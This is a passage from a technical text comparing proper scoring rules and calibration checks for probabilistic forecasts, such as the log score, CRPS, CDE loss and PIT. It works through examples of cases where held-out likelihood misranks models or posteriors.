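A standard Gaussian assigns a probability of about $10^{-23}$ to values more than 10 standard deviations from the mean. If such a value appears among 1,000 genuine observations, the forecast was wrong about something that may matter a great deal to an insurer or an engineer, and 50 nats is a fair measure of the evidence against the forecast. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the user needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before calling an event nearly impossible.

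The opposing worry is that the log score's occasional huge penalties will make forecasters too cautious. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), which is about training people to make forecasts, speculates that these penalties could make trainees afraid of high confidence even where it is justified. A modeller who chooses among models by held-out likelihood may likewise reject a justifiably confident model because of one bad test point.

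The defence is strongest when only one of the models gives the rare event a realistic probability, and weaker when neither does. For example, a Gaussian forecast 20% wider than the standard Gaussian scores 15 nats better on an outcome of 10. Yet it gives values that far out a probability of about $10^{-16}$, which is as useless to an insurer as the standard Gaussian's $10^{-23}$. On ordinary data the wider forecast scores 0.03 nats per row worse, so a single such outlier would put it first in a test set of 500 points or fewer.

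## Other scores and checks for probabilistic predictions

The log score is sensitive to spikes and outliers because it uses the logarithm of a density at a single point. Some alternatives compare cumulative probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and others limit the penalty for any one surprising outcome. They avoid some of the log score's problems, but each gives too little weight to something else.

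### The continuous ranked probability score

Let $F(t)$ be the predicted probability that the target is at most $t$. Once the outcome $y$ is known, the perfect forecast would have been a step from 0 to 1 at $y$. The CRPS is the squared distance between the forecast and that step:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

At each threshold $t$, the integrand is the Brier score for the event that the target is at most $t$, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds. Lower scores are better. The CRPS has the same unit as the target, and the statistician Gneiting points out that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

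A second form uses two independent draws $X$ and $X'$ from the forecast:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb E|X-y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|$$

We can show that the two forms agree by writing both terms of the second form as integrals over $t$. The first term has integrand $F$ below $y$ and $1-F$ above it, and the second has integrand $F(1-F)$ everywhere. Subtracting the second integrand from the first gives $F^2$ below $y$ and $(1-F)^2$ above it, which is the integrand of the first form.

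For a Gaussian forecast with $z = (y-\mu)/\sigma$, the integral is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right]$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. In the worked example with outcomes of 1 and 3 metres, the narrow forecast scores 0.15 and 1.92 metres and the wide forecast 0.47 and 1.20. The wide forecast has the better average, 0.84 against 1.03, as it did under the log score. But the outcome at 3 no longer swamps everything else, because the CRPS doesn't square the distance.

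A mixture density network needs only a little more work. With

$$A(m,s) = m\,\big(2\Phi(m/s)-1\big) + 2s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

for the average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean $m$ and width $s$, the score of a mixture is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,A(y-\mu_k,\sigma_k) - \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}\pi_j\pi_k\,A\Big(\mu_j-\mu_k,\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_k^2}\Big)$$

The expectation form also works for forecasts that consist only of simulated values, such as weather ensembles, but a small ensemble can inflate the score. If ten members come from the true distribution and the analyst averages $|X-X'|$ over all 100 pairs, ten of those pairs compare a member with itself, and the expected CRPS is 10% too high. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, give a corrected formula that excludes those pairs.

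### When the log score and the CRPS disagree

Suppose the outcome is 0. One forecast has sharp peaks at 0 and 10, and the other is a single broad curve centred at 1.

| Forecast | Log density at 0 | CRPS at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of N(0, 0.1²) and N(10, 0.1²) | 0.69 | 2.51 |
| N(1, 1) | −1.42 | 0.60 |

The mixture does better under the log score because its density at 0 is about eight times higher, but worse under the CRPS because half of its probability is ten units away.

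The log score's ranking is right for someone who can act on both possibilities. For example, the same galaxy colours can fit two very different redshifts, and an astronomer planning follow-up observations wants to know which two to check. The mixture assigns a probability of 48% to the range within 0.2 of the outcome, compared with 10% for the single Gaussian.

The CRPS ranking is right for someone who must commit to one number and whose loss grows with the distance between that number and the outcome. Suppose a grid operator buys power in advance, and each unit of shortage costs $\alpha$ while each unit of surplus costs $1-\alpha$. The best purchase is the $\alpha$ quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with probability $\alpha$. The CRPS is twice the operator's loss averaged over all values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For every $\alpha$ above one half, an operator who trusted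 the mixture would buy about 10 units when none were needed.

One outcome can't show which model is better, though. If half of all outcomes fall near 0 and half near 10, with the same small spread as the mixture's peaks, the mixture does better on both scores, with an average CRPS of 2.5 against 4.5 for the other forecast and an average log density of 0.19 against −21. But if every outcome falls near 0, both forecasts are wrong and the scores still disagree, however large the test set is.

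The mixture also illustrates Du's objection to the CRPS. At an outcome of 5, in the middle of the gap, its CRPS is 2.47, slightly better than at 0, even though its log density at 5 is about −1,249.

### The CDE loss and the density power divergence

The CDE loss is the quadratic score under the name that researchers use in conditional density estimation. It comes from the squared distance between the model's density $q$ and the true density $p$:

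$$\int (q-p)^2\,dz = \int q^2\,dz - 2\int q\,p\,dz + \int p^2\,dz$$

The last term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The integral in the middle term is the expected value of $q$ at the outcome, and the average of $q(y)$ over the test rows estimates it. For one row, this leaves $\int q(z)^2\,dz - 2\,q(y)$, the formula given earlier.

Unlike the log score, the CDE loss limits the penalty for an outlier. For a standard Gaussian forecast, the loss is −0.52 when the outcome is at the centre and 0.28 when it is either 10 or 100 standard deviations away. A misplaced decimal point therefore does little harm, but the loss also barely distinguishes a forecast that gave a real rare event a small density from one that gave it almost none.

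The density power divergence connects this loss with the log score through a parameter $\beta > 0$:

$$\int q(z)^{1+\beta}\,dz - \Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)\,q(y)^\beta$$

This loss equals the CDE loss at $\beta = 1$ and approaches the NLL, apart from a constant, as $\beta$ approaches 0. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a standard Gaussian forecast, it rises from −4.2 at the centre to 0.8 far away. That is an increase of 5, whereas the log score gives an outcome 10 standard deviations out a penalty 50 larger than at the centre. The analyst has to choose $\beta$ before seeing the results, because different values can rank different models first.

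### The log score on fixed bins

Another way to limit the score is to divide the target's range into bins, use the same bins for every model, and take the logarithm of the probability each model gave to the bin containing the outcome. As with the rounding intervals discussed earlier, the score can't exceed 0, but these bins needn't reflect how the data were recorded.

The score ignores how probability is distributed within a bin, so wide bins can hide merged peaks. It also gives no credit for probability placed in bins close to the correct one, as in the earlier rainfall example. The ranked probability score, a discrete version of the CRPS, does give this credit because it compares cumulative probabilities over the bins.

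### What repeated values do to each score

In this example, 5% of the targets equal exactly 0 and the rest follow a standard Gaussian. A smooth model predicts the standard Gaussian for every target. A second model moves 5% of its probability into a spike of width $s$ at 0. The table gives the second model's expected improvement over the first under four scores, with bins of width 0.1 for the binned log score.

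| Width of the spike | Log score | CDE loss | CRPS | Log score on bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 0.0006 | 0.023 |
| One millionth | 0.49 | 1,290 | 0.0006 | 0.023 |
| One billionth | 0.84 | 1.29 million | 0.0006 | 0.023 |

The CDE loss is the worst of the four here. If a value has true probability $p$, a spike on it with weight $w$ and width $s$ changes the expected loss by about

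$$\frac{0.28\,w^2 - 0.80\,p\,w}{s}$$

The positive term comes from the squared density and the negative term from the outcomes that land on the spike. The total is negative whenever $w$ is less than about $2.8p$, and in that case it falls without limit as the spike narrows. Making the spike a thousand times narrower multiplies the gain by a thousand, whereas each such narrowing adds the same 0.35 nats to the log score. At any fixed small width, the loss is lowest when the spike's weight is about 1.4 times the true probability. Under the density power divergence, the gain grows like $s^{-\beta}$, which is slower for small $\beta$ but still has no limit.

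The CRPS avoids this problem because it stays finite even when a forecast puts all its probability on one point, and narrowing the spike barely improves it. But getting the repeated value right also has little effect on the score. The improvement of 0.0006 is about 0.1% of the model's expected score of 0.55. Someone who needs to know the chance of exactly zero rainfall should score that event separately.

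The binned log score gives more credit for the spike, but gives full credit only if the spike has the right weight. The improvement depends on the bins. With bins of width 0.001, it would be 0.20 nats instead of 0.023.

Software can hide these differences. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict distributions from tabular data, smooths any point masses onto a grid before computing density-based scores but leaves them intact for the CRPS. Smoothing keeps the density-based scores finite, but the grid spacing then determines how much a spike can improve them.

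### Rare events and weighted scores

The CRPS is also insensitive to small probabilities. On the earlier test set, with 999 points from a standard Gaussian and one at 10, the forecast that gave 1% weight to a wide component beat the plain Gaussian by more than 0.03 nats per row under the log score. Under the CRPS, the plain Gaussian scores better by about 0.0001.

The CRPS compares probabilities by their squared difference. In this test set, 0.1% of outcomes exceed 5. The plain Gaussian gives that event a probability of about three in ten million, and the mixture gives it 0.31%. The Gaussian is off by 0.1 percentage points and the mixture by 0.21, so the Gaussian scores better at this threshold. An insurer would prefer the mixture, because the Gaussian practically rules the event out.

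An analyst who cares about extremes might try to multiply each row's score by a weight $w(y)$ that is large for extreme outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen explain why this fails. When the truth is $p$, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer $p$ but

$$\frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\int w(z)\,p(z)\,dz}$$

If the weight is 1 above some level and 0 below it, the best strategy is to predict that every outcome will be above that level. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by putting the weight on the thresholds instead of the outcomes:

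$$\int w(t)\,\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1\{t\ge y\}\big)^2\,dt$$

The score still counts every row, including the ordinary ones, and stays proper. A related version weights the quantile levels. For example, *ScoringBench* uses the weight $\alpha^2$ to emphasize the upper tail.

Weighting changes which thresholds count but not how the score compares probabilities. With all the weight above 5, the plain Gaussian still scores better than the mixture in the example. Scores that keep the logarithm are more sensitive. The continuous ranked logarithmic score replaces the Brier score at each threshold with a log score, so it accounts for distance and penalizes near-zero probabilities. For a Gaussian forecast, its penalty grows with the cube of the outcome's distance from the mean, so it is even more vulnerable to a bad data point than the ordinary log score.

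Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) caution in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* that two forecasts can have nearly equal expected scores but very different tails. They also caution that judging predictions of rare events can take large samples, even with a suitable score.

### Scoring an interval

Some users need only a range. The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed, judges a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

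$$(u-l) + \frac2\alpha\,(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\} + \frac2\alpha\,(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score on every row and subtracts 20 times as much on the rows where the outcome is higher. The two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the upper end, as they should for a central 90% interval.

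In the example with outcomes of 1 and 3 metres, the narrow forecast's 90% interval is 1.64 metres wide and misses the second outcome by 1.38 metres. The narrow forecast scores 1.64 on the first outcome and 29.2 on the second. The wide forecast's interval contains both outcomes and scores 6.58 each time.

The score stays finite when values repeat. It depends on the forecast only through the two end points, so a forecast with two peaks and one with a single broad hump get the same score if their end points match.

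### Several targets at once

The energy score extends the CRPS to a vector of targets by replacing the absolute value with the ordinary distance between points:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,\mathbf y) = \mathbb E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf y\| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|\mathbf X-\mathbf X'\|$$

According to *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), there is usually no closed formula, so analysts estimate both terms by drawing samples from the forecast.

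Critics say the energy score barely changes when a forecast gets the dependence between targets wrong. Suppose the two targets are independent standard Gaussians. One forecast has the right standard deviations but a correlation of 0.8, and another has no correlation but doubles both standard deviations.

| Error in the forecast | Rise in expected energy score | Rise in expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
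| Correlation 0.8 instead of 0 | 0.025 | 1.27 |
| Both widths doubled | 0.144 | 0.64 |

The log score penalizes the false correlation twice as much as the doubled widths, but the energy score penalizes it only about a sixth as much. That energy-score penalty is only 3% of the true distribution's expected score of 0.89.

*Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score and the multivariate Gini mean* (2020) traces this criticism of the energy score to a 2013 working paper by Pinson and Tastu, who based it on simulations with multivariate Gaussians. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) disputes it. Pinson and Tastu measured the percentage by which the score changes. The 2019 paper argues that this is a poor measure of sensitivity because what matters is whether a test can tell the forecasts apart, which also depends on how much the score differences vary from row to row. The energy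 score did best by that standard in the paper's simulations. This is a good reply to the claim that the energy score can't detect wrong correlations, but it doesn't help an analyst who averages over many kinds of error, because an error in the widths can still outweigh a much more serious one in the correlation.

In *Scoring rule nets*, Roordink and Hess propose a score that responds more strongly to correlation. For two targets, it adds the CRPS of the first target's predicted distribution to the CRPS of the second target's predicted distribution given the observed value of the first. It has exact formulas for mixtures of Gaussians, which makes it practical for mixture density networks. In their simulation, it rose more than the log and energy scores when the predicted correlation was wrong. However, no version of it is strictly proper for every distribution with a finite mean. The exceptions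 are distributions that are neither purely continuous nor purely discrete, such as those with an excess of exact zeros.

For each pair of targets, the variogram score compares the expected value of $|X_i-X_j|^r$ under the forecast with the observed $|y_i-y_j|^r$, where $r$ is a chosen power (scoringrules, *The theory of proper scoring rules*). It works best alongside another score because it uses only differences, so adding 100 to every target's forecast wouldn't change it.

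### Too wide or too narrow

Different proper scores can rank a forecast that is too wide and one that is too narrow in opposite orders, as the earlier example of Gaussians with widths of 2 and 0.5 showed. The table shows how far each forecast's expected score is from the best possible value when the true width is 1.

| Score | Forecast twice as wide | Forecast half as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.32 | 0.81 |
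| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| CDE loss | 0.066 | 0.133 |

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the results for the CRPS and the CDE loss don't depend on the Gaussian shape. Write $d(a,b)$ for the expected loss, above the minimum, when the forecast has width $a$ and the truth has width $b$. Under the CRPS, $d(a,b) = d(b,a)$, and multiplying both widths by $c$ multiplies $d$ by $c$. For any factor $c>1$,

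$$d(c,1) = d(1,c) = c\,d(1/c,1)$$

so a forecast that is too wide by a factor of $c$ always costs $c$ times as much as one that is too narrow by the same factor. The energy score has the same bias towards narrow forecasts. For the CDE loss, multiplying both widths by $c$ divides $d$ by $c$, which reverses the conclusion.

The same scaling affects averages over rows with different amounts of noise. Wide rows dominate an average CRPS, as Bolin and Wallin point out, while narrow rows dominate an average CDE loss. If the true widths of two rows are 0.1 and 1, and each forecast is twice as wide as it should be, the narrow row adds ten times as much to the CDE loss as the wide row and a tenth as much to the CRPS.

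To test the asymmetry on real data, Buchweitz and colleagues took 30 climate models' simulations of summer maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2014 at 3,055 places and aligned each forecast's mean with the observations. Replacing forecasts that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor improved the average CRPS distance for all 30 models. The average KL divergence improved for all 30 when they instead made the too-narrow forecasts too wide by the same factor. The asymmetry can also change how models rank on a leaderboard.

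The log score also gives forecasters a reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster must report a Gaussian, and the standard deviation in the test data will be either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The best standard deviation to report is 1.46 under the log score, 1.15 under the CRPS and 0.86 under the CDE loss. All three scores are still proper, since an equal mixture of the two Gaussians would beat all three reports. But real models rarely contain the true distribution, so the score influences whether the selected model is too cautious or too confident.

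### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT

A score summarizes forecast quality in one number, so it doesn't show what is wrong with a bad forecast, but calibration checks can. Forecasts are calibrated if the outcomes behave like draws from the predicted distributions, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predicted distributions are. *ScoringBench* measures it by the average predicted standard deviation. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting as making predictions as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

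The most common check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted cumulative probability at the outcome:

$$u_i = F(y_i\mid x_i)$$

If the forecasts are the true conditional distributions and have no jumps, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the outcome has probability $a$ of falling below the $a$ quantile. Analysts check this with a histogram of the values. When forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land in the tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias produces a slope.

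The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic reduces the histogram to one number, the largest gap between the share of PIT values below $a$ and $a$ itself. With 1,000 independent test rows, a gap above about 0.043 is significant at the 5% level. Interval coverage is a simpler check that compares the share of outcomes inside the 90% intervals with 90%. For example, Gaussian forecasts three quarters as wide as the true distribution cover 78% of outcomes.

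Repeated values complicate these checks. If a forecast correctly gives the value 0 a probability of 5%, its cumulative distribution jumps there, and all the zeros get the same PIT value. The usual remedy is to draw a random number between the bottom and the top of the jump for each zero. A smooth model with no jump at 0 produces a tall, thin bar in a finely divided histogram. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can fail to detect this. With 5% zeros, the gap is only 0.025, which would be significant only with about 3,000 rows or more.

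Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, trained mixture density networks on 57 datasets by minimizing the NLL. They measured the average gap between each probability level $a$ and the share of PIT values below it. After correcting for the 57 tests, they rejected calibration on 11 datasets. Training on a proper score therefore doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts in practice.

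### A useless model that passes

A model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the overall distribution of the target passes the PIT check. Its cumulative distribution function $F$ is the same on every row, and the outcomes, taken together, follow that distribution, so the values $F(y_i)$ are uniform. The model passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the same reason, and its 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes.

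Suppose $y = x + e$, where $x$ is a standard Gaussian input and $e$ is Gaussian noise of width 0.5.

| Measure | Model that uses $x$ | Model that ignores $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| PIT histogram | Flat | Flat |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Expected log density | −0.73 | −1.53 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Expected CDE loss | −0.56 | −0.25 |

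Calibration checks can't distinguish the two models, but all three proper scores do. Sharpness would distinguish them too, but only because both are calibrated. Used alone, sharpness would favour a model whose predictions are confident but wrong.

Astronomers have used such a model as a control. *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory Legacy* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve methods of predicting redshifts, using 44,404 simulated galaxies for training and 399,356 for testing. One method, trainZ, gave every galaxy the overall redshift distribution of the training set. It did well on the PIT and other checks based on cumulative probabilities, but poorly on the CDE loss. In *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026), trainZ again had a much worse CDE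 loss than the real methods.

A partial remedy is to check the PIT separately for different groups of inputs. In the example above, the model that ignores $x$ has an average PIT value of 0.79 on rows where $x$ is near 1, when it should be 0.5. The analyst has to choose the groups, and a model can still fail within a group.

When a model predicts several targets, checking each one separately can't detect a wrong correlation between them. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen give an example with ten successive values of a series, where the forecasts were right at every time point but wrong about how the values moved together. The error was visible in histograms of the outcome's rank among simulated series, where the rank was based on all ten values at once.

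### What each measure detects

| Measure | What it responds to | What it can miss | Effect of repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | Density at the outcome, including tiny values | Distance to the outcome | A narrow spike gains without limit |
| Log score on fixed bins | Probability of the outcome's bin | Shape within a bin, distance between bins | Limited gain, which depends on bin width |
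| CRPS | Cumulative probabilities and distance | Errors in small tail probabilities, low density between peaks | Finite, with little credit for predicting them |
| Weighted CRPS | Chosen thresholds or quantiles | Errors elsewhere, ratios of small probabilities | Usually finite |
| CDE loss | Squared distance between densities | Size of an outlier, differences in the tails | A narrow spike gains without limit, and fastest |
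| Density power divergence | Between the log score and the CDE loss | Very distant outcomes, more so for large $\beta$ | A narrow spike gains without limit |
| Interval score | Width of an interval and distance of misses | Everything except the two end points | Finite |
| Energy score | Joint distribution of several targets | Wrong dependence, when other errors are larger | Finite |
| PIT and Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic | Average bias and wrong widths | Whether the model uses its inputs | Needs random values at jumps |
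| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes inside the interval | Width of the interval, unused inputs | Can be above or below the target even for a correct forecast |
| Sharpness | Concentration of the forecasts | Whether the forecasts are right | No direct effect |

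## Simulations and constructed examples with a known truth

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true distribution and can check whether the model with the higher held-out likelihood is also better in other respects. Deshpande and colleagues built several small examples in which the model with the higher likelihood is not better in other respects.

Their examples mostly concern Bayesian models, which involve two distributions. The posterior is a distribution over the model's parameters, such as the slope of a line, given the training data $D$. The predictive distribution is the forecast for a new target, and it averages the model's density over the posterior:

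$$p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

Computing the exact posterior often takes too much computing time, so analysts use approximations and commonly compare them by held-out likelihood. But held-out likelihood scores the forecast, and a good forecast doesn't require an accurate posterior.

### A worse posterior with a better score

In the first example, the data are 100 points around a straight line, with noise whose variance changes with $x$. The model also fits a straight line, but it assumes constant noise. Its posterior can be computed exactly, so Deshpande and colleagues could start from an accurate approximation, widen it in steps and score each version on 10,000 test points.

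The score rose as the approximation got worse. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.63 to 1.07, while the interval from the highest-scoring approximation runs from −0.29 to 1.99. A researcher using the exact posterior would conclude that $y$ increases with $x$, but one using the approximation couldn't rule out that it decreases.

The model fixes the noise variance at 1, which is too small for these data. Its forecast also includes the uncertainty about the line. If the slope and intercept each have posterior variance $v$ and are uncorrelated, the forecast's variance is

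$$1 + v\,(1+x^2)$$

The two intervals correspond to $v \approx 0.013$ and $v \approx 0.34$. Suppose the true noise variance at $x=0$ is 1.7 and the predicted mean is right.

| Forecast at $x=0$ | Variance | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.01 | 1.76 |
| Widened posterior | 1.34 | 1.70 |
| Correct variance | 1.70 | 1.68 |

The extra uncertainty about the line makes up for nearly half of the missing noise variance. This improves the forecast, but the data don't justify that much uncertainty about the slope.

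### Choosing a learning rate by held-out likelihood

Ordinary tuning can widen a posterior, even though few people would do so by hand. Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) approximates the posterior of a neural network. Training by gradient descent on random batches normally ends with small steps so that the parameters settle. SWAG instead keeps the steps large enough for the parameters to keep moving around the optimum, and fits a Gaussian to the values they take.

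The size of the steps, called the learning rate, largely determines the width of that Gaussian. Take one parameter $\theta$, measured from its optimum, with curvature $h$, learning rate $\eta$ and random gradient errors $\varepsilon_t$ of variance $c$. Each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(h\theta_t + \varepsilon_t)$$

Once the variance $V$ of $\theta$ has stopped changing, it satisfies $V = (1-\eta h)^2 V + \eta^2 c$, which gives

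$$V = \frac{\eta\,c}{h\,(2-\eta h)}$$

For small learning rates, multiplying the learning rate by ten multiplies the variance by about ten, but the exact posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate.

Deshpande and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a curved relationship, using SWAG with several learning rates. The learning rate with the highest held-out likelihood gave the worst approximation to the exact posterior. It produced wide forecasts, which covered more of the points that a straight line misses.

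### When the model is correct

Both of those models are misspecified, but Deshpande and colleagues found the same effect with a correct model and few observations. Some approximations wider than the exact posterior scored higher than it did, although the score fell again when the approximations were too wide.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. The unknown parameter $\theta$ has a standard Gaussian prior, and each observation equals $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The true value of $\theta$ is 2, and the single training observation is also 2. The exact posterior has mean 1, halfway between the prior mean and the observation, and variance 0.5.

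| Posterior variance | Forecast | Expected NLL on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (exact) | N(1, 1.5) | 1.79 |
| 1 | N(1, 2) | 1.77 |
| 3 | N(1, 4) | 1.86 |

The prior has pulled the mean one unit away from the truth, and a somewhat wider forecast allows for that error. Averaged over true values drawn from the prior, the squared error of the exact posterior's mean is 0.5, which equals the posterior variance, and no other forecast from the same data has a better expected score. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) traces this optimality of exact Bayesian inference under a correct model to Aitchison in 1975 and Zellner in 1988. But an analyst has one dataset with one true value, and in that case a different posterior can score better, however large the test set is.

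### Higher likelihood, worse point predictions

Deshpande and colleagues also give cases in which the model with the higher held-out likelihood has the larger root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared distance between the predicted mean and the target. Noise that varies between rows is enough to produce such a case. Suppose the noise has width 0.5 on half the rows and width 2 on the other half. Model A predicts both widths correctly, but its mean is off by 0.5 on the noisier rows. Model B predicts every mean correctly but uses a width of 1.46 for every row.

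| Model | Expected NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct widths | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| B, correct means | 1.80 | 1.46 |

Model A is better for someone who needs to know which predictions to trust, and model B is better for someone who only uses the mean.

The disagreement can be much larger in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict how an object slides in a simulated one-dimensional world. A network that predicts a Student t distribution had the highest held-out likelihood, 11.3 nats, with an RMSE of 0.0155. VBEM, a method that puts a prior on the variance, had the lowest RMSE, 0.0039, but a held-out likelihood of only 3.8 nats. A robot planner that uses only the predicted position would do better with VBEM.

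### Has the score failed?

A good defense of held-out likelihood is that its guarantee concerns only how close a forecast is to the distribution of the data, not how close an approximate posterior is to the exact one or how accurate the mean is. In the straight-line example, the widened posterior does give better forecasts.

Some statisticians now aim for this deliberately. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) argues that when the model is wrong, the exact posterior generally won't give adequate predictive uncertainty, however much data there is. In the straight-line example, more training data would narrow the posterior and bring the forecast's variance down towards 1, which is still too small. The paper instead chooses a distribution over parameters by how well it forecasts. This distribution can stay wide even with unlimited data, so a researcher can't interpret its interval for a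 slope in the usual way. It is also harder to compute, because standard sampling algorithms don't work for it.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify presenting a higher held-out likelihood as evidence of a more accurate posterior, which is the practice Deshpande and colleagues criticize. They advise deciding first what the analysis is for. Held-out likelihood is suitable when the goal is a predictive distribution close to that of the data. If the goal is an accurate posterior or a small prediction error, the analyst should measure that directly.

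### When the posterior is the target

In simulation-based inference, a common setting, held-out likelihood does measure the accuracy of a posterior. A scientist draws parameters $y$ from a prior, runs a simulator on each draw, and trains a network to predict $y$ from the simulator's output $x$. The true conditional density of $y$ given $x$ is therefore the exact posterior.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) compares two such networks on a simulation of a falling feather. Their expected log densities were 1.55 and 0.897. Statistical tests rejected the first network but not the second, even though the first is closer to the exact posterior in KL divergence by about 0.65 nats. A test can fail to reject a vague approximation because it checks only some of the exact posterior's properties.

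If the problem is simple enough, the exact posterior's score is also known, and it shows how much a model could still improve. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) reports results for normalizing flows trained on 10,000 simulated pairs from a Gaussian problem with 200 unknowns. The table includes a variance ratio, which is the average squared error divided by the predicted variance. This ratio should be 1, and a lower value means the estimated posteriors are too wide.

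| Forecast | Held-out likelihood | Gap to exact posterior | Variance ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | −122.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.200 |
| One flow | −169.7 | 46.8 | 0.98 | 0.306 |
| Mixture of 10 flows | −159.2 | 36.4 | 0.68 | 0.251 |
| Mixture of 30 flows | −156.6 | 33.8 | 0.66 | 0.246 |

Averaging 30 flows improved the score by 13 nats but made the predicted uncertainty less accurate, because the mean became more accurate and the spread did not shrink to match. On a harder problem, where the exact posterior scores 178.7, a mixture of 30 Gaussian networks raised the score from −101 to −56, but the variance ratio went from 1.5 (too narrow) to 0.25 (far too wide).

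### Less uncertainty, or a better description of it?

Kelen, Jung and Benczúr (2025) argue in *Quantification vs. Reduction* that this ambiguity affects much of the reported progress in uncertainty estimation. A method can improve its NLL by making smaller errors or by describing its errors more accurately, and the score doesn't show which happened. The paper is a workshop poster marked as work in progress, but its main argument is short enough to check.

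Suppose a model's errors have root mean square $r$ and it predicts a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ everywhere. Its expected NLL is

$$\underbrace{1.42 + \ln r}_{\text{size of the errors}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ln\frac{\sigma}{r} + \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac12}_{\text{wrong width}}$$

The second part is zero when $\sigma = r$ and positive otherwise. A model with $r = 1$ and the correct width scores 1.42. A model with $r = 0.5$ that predicts a width of 0.75, which is 1.5 times the correct width, scores 0.85. The second model scores 0.57 nats better, although its 90% intervals contain about 99% of outcomes if the errors are Gaussian.

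Kelen and colleagues go too far in saying that the theory of proper scores doesn't apply to a noiseless target. They argue that each model then has its own error distribution to describe, but the distribution of the target given the inputs is the same for every model, and a proper score correctly favors a model that gets closer to it. However, a better NLL doesn't establish that a model describes its own errors more accurately.

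A well-known case is Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and repeating the prediction. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) points out that in the original paper, Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat two other methods in held-out likelihood on all ten datasets, but also had a lower RMSE on nine of them. The better likelihoods could therefore have come from more accurate predicted means alone. Reporting RMSE next to the likelihood lets readers spot this possibility, and giving every method the same predicted means would isolate the effect of the predicted widths.

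The poster's other result concerns uncertainty about the variance itself. A model may be unsure whether the noise is large or small, and in the standard Bayesian treatment its forecast is then a Student t distribution instead of a Gaussian. By the law of total variance, the forecast's overall variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

so only the expected value of $\sigma^2$ matters, and doubt about it changes just the shape of the curve. Kelen and colleagues conclude that this doubt has almost no effect on scores.

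The effect is small. In one example, the targets come from a standard Gaussian, and the forecast has the right overall variance but extreme uncertainty about $\sigma^2$, whose standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean. This forecast is a Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1. It scores 0.025 nats worse than the true density, a smaller loss than that of a Gaussian forecast that is 20% too wide. Its entropy is also lower than the standard Gaussian's, 1.37 against 1.42, so entropy doesn't reflect the added uncertainty about $\sigma^2$.

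The result holds for ordinary outcomes but not for outliers. At 10 standard deviations, the same t forecast has an NLL of 11.3 and the Gaussian 50.9. A benchmark without outliers will therefore hardly distinguish a model that accounts for uncertainty in its variance from one that doesn't, even though the difference could matter a lot if an extreme value occurs later.

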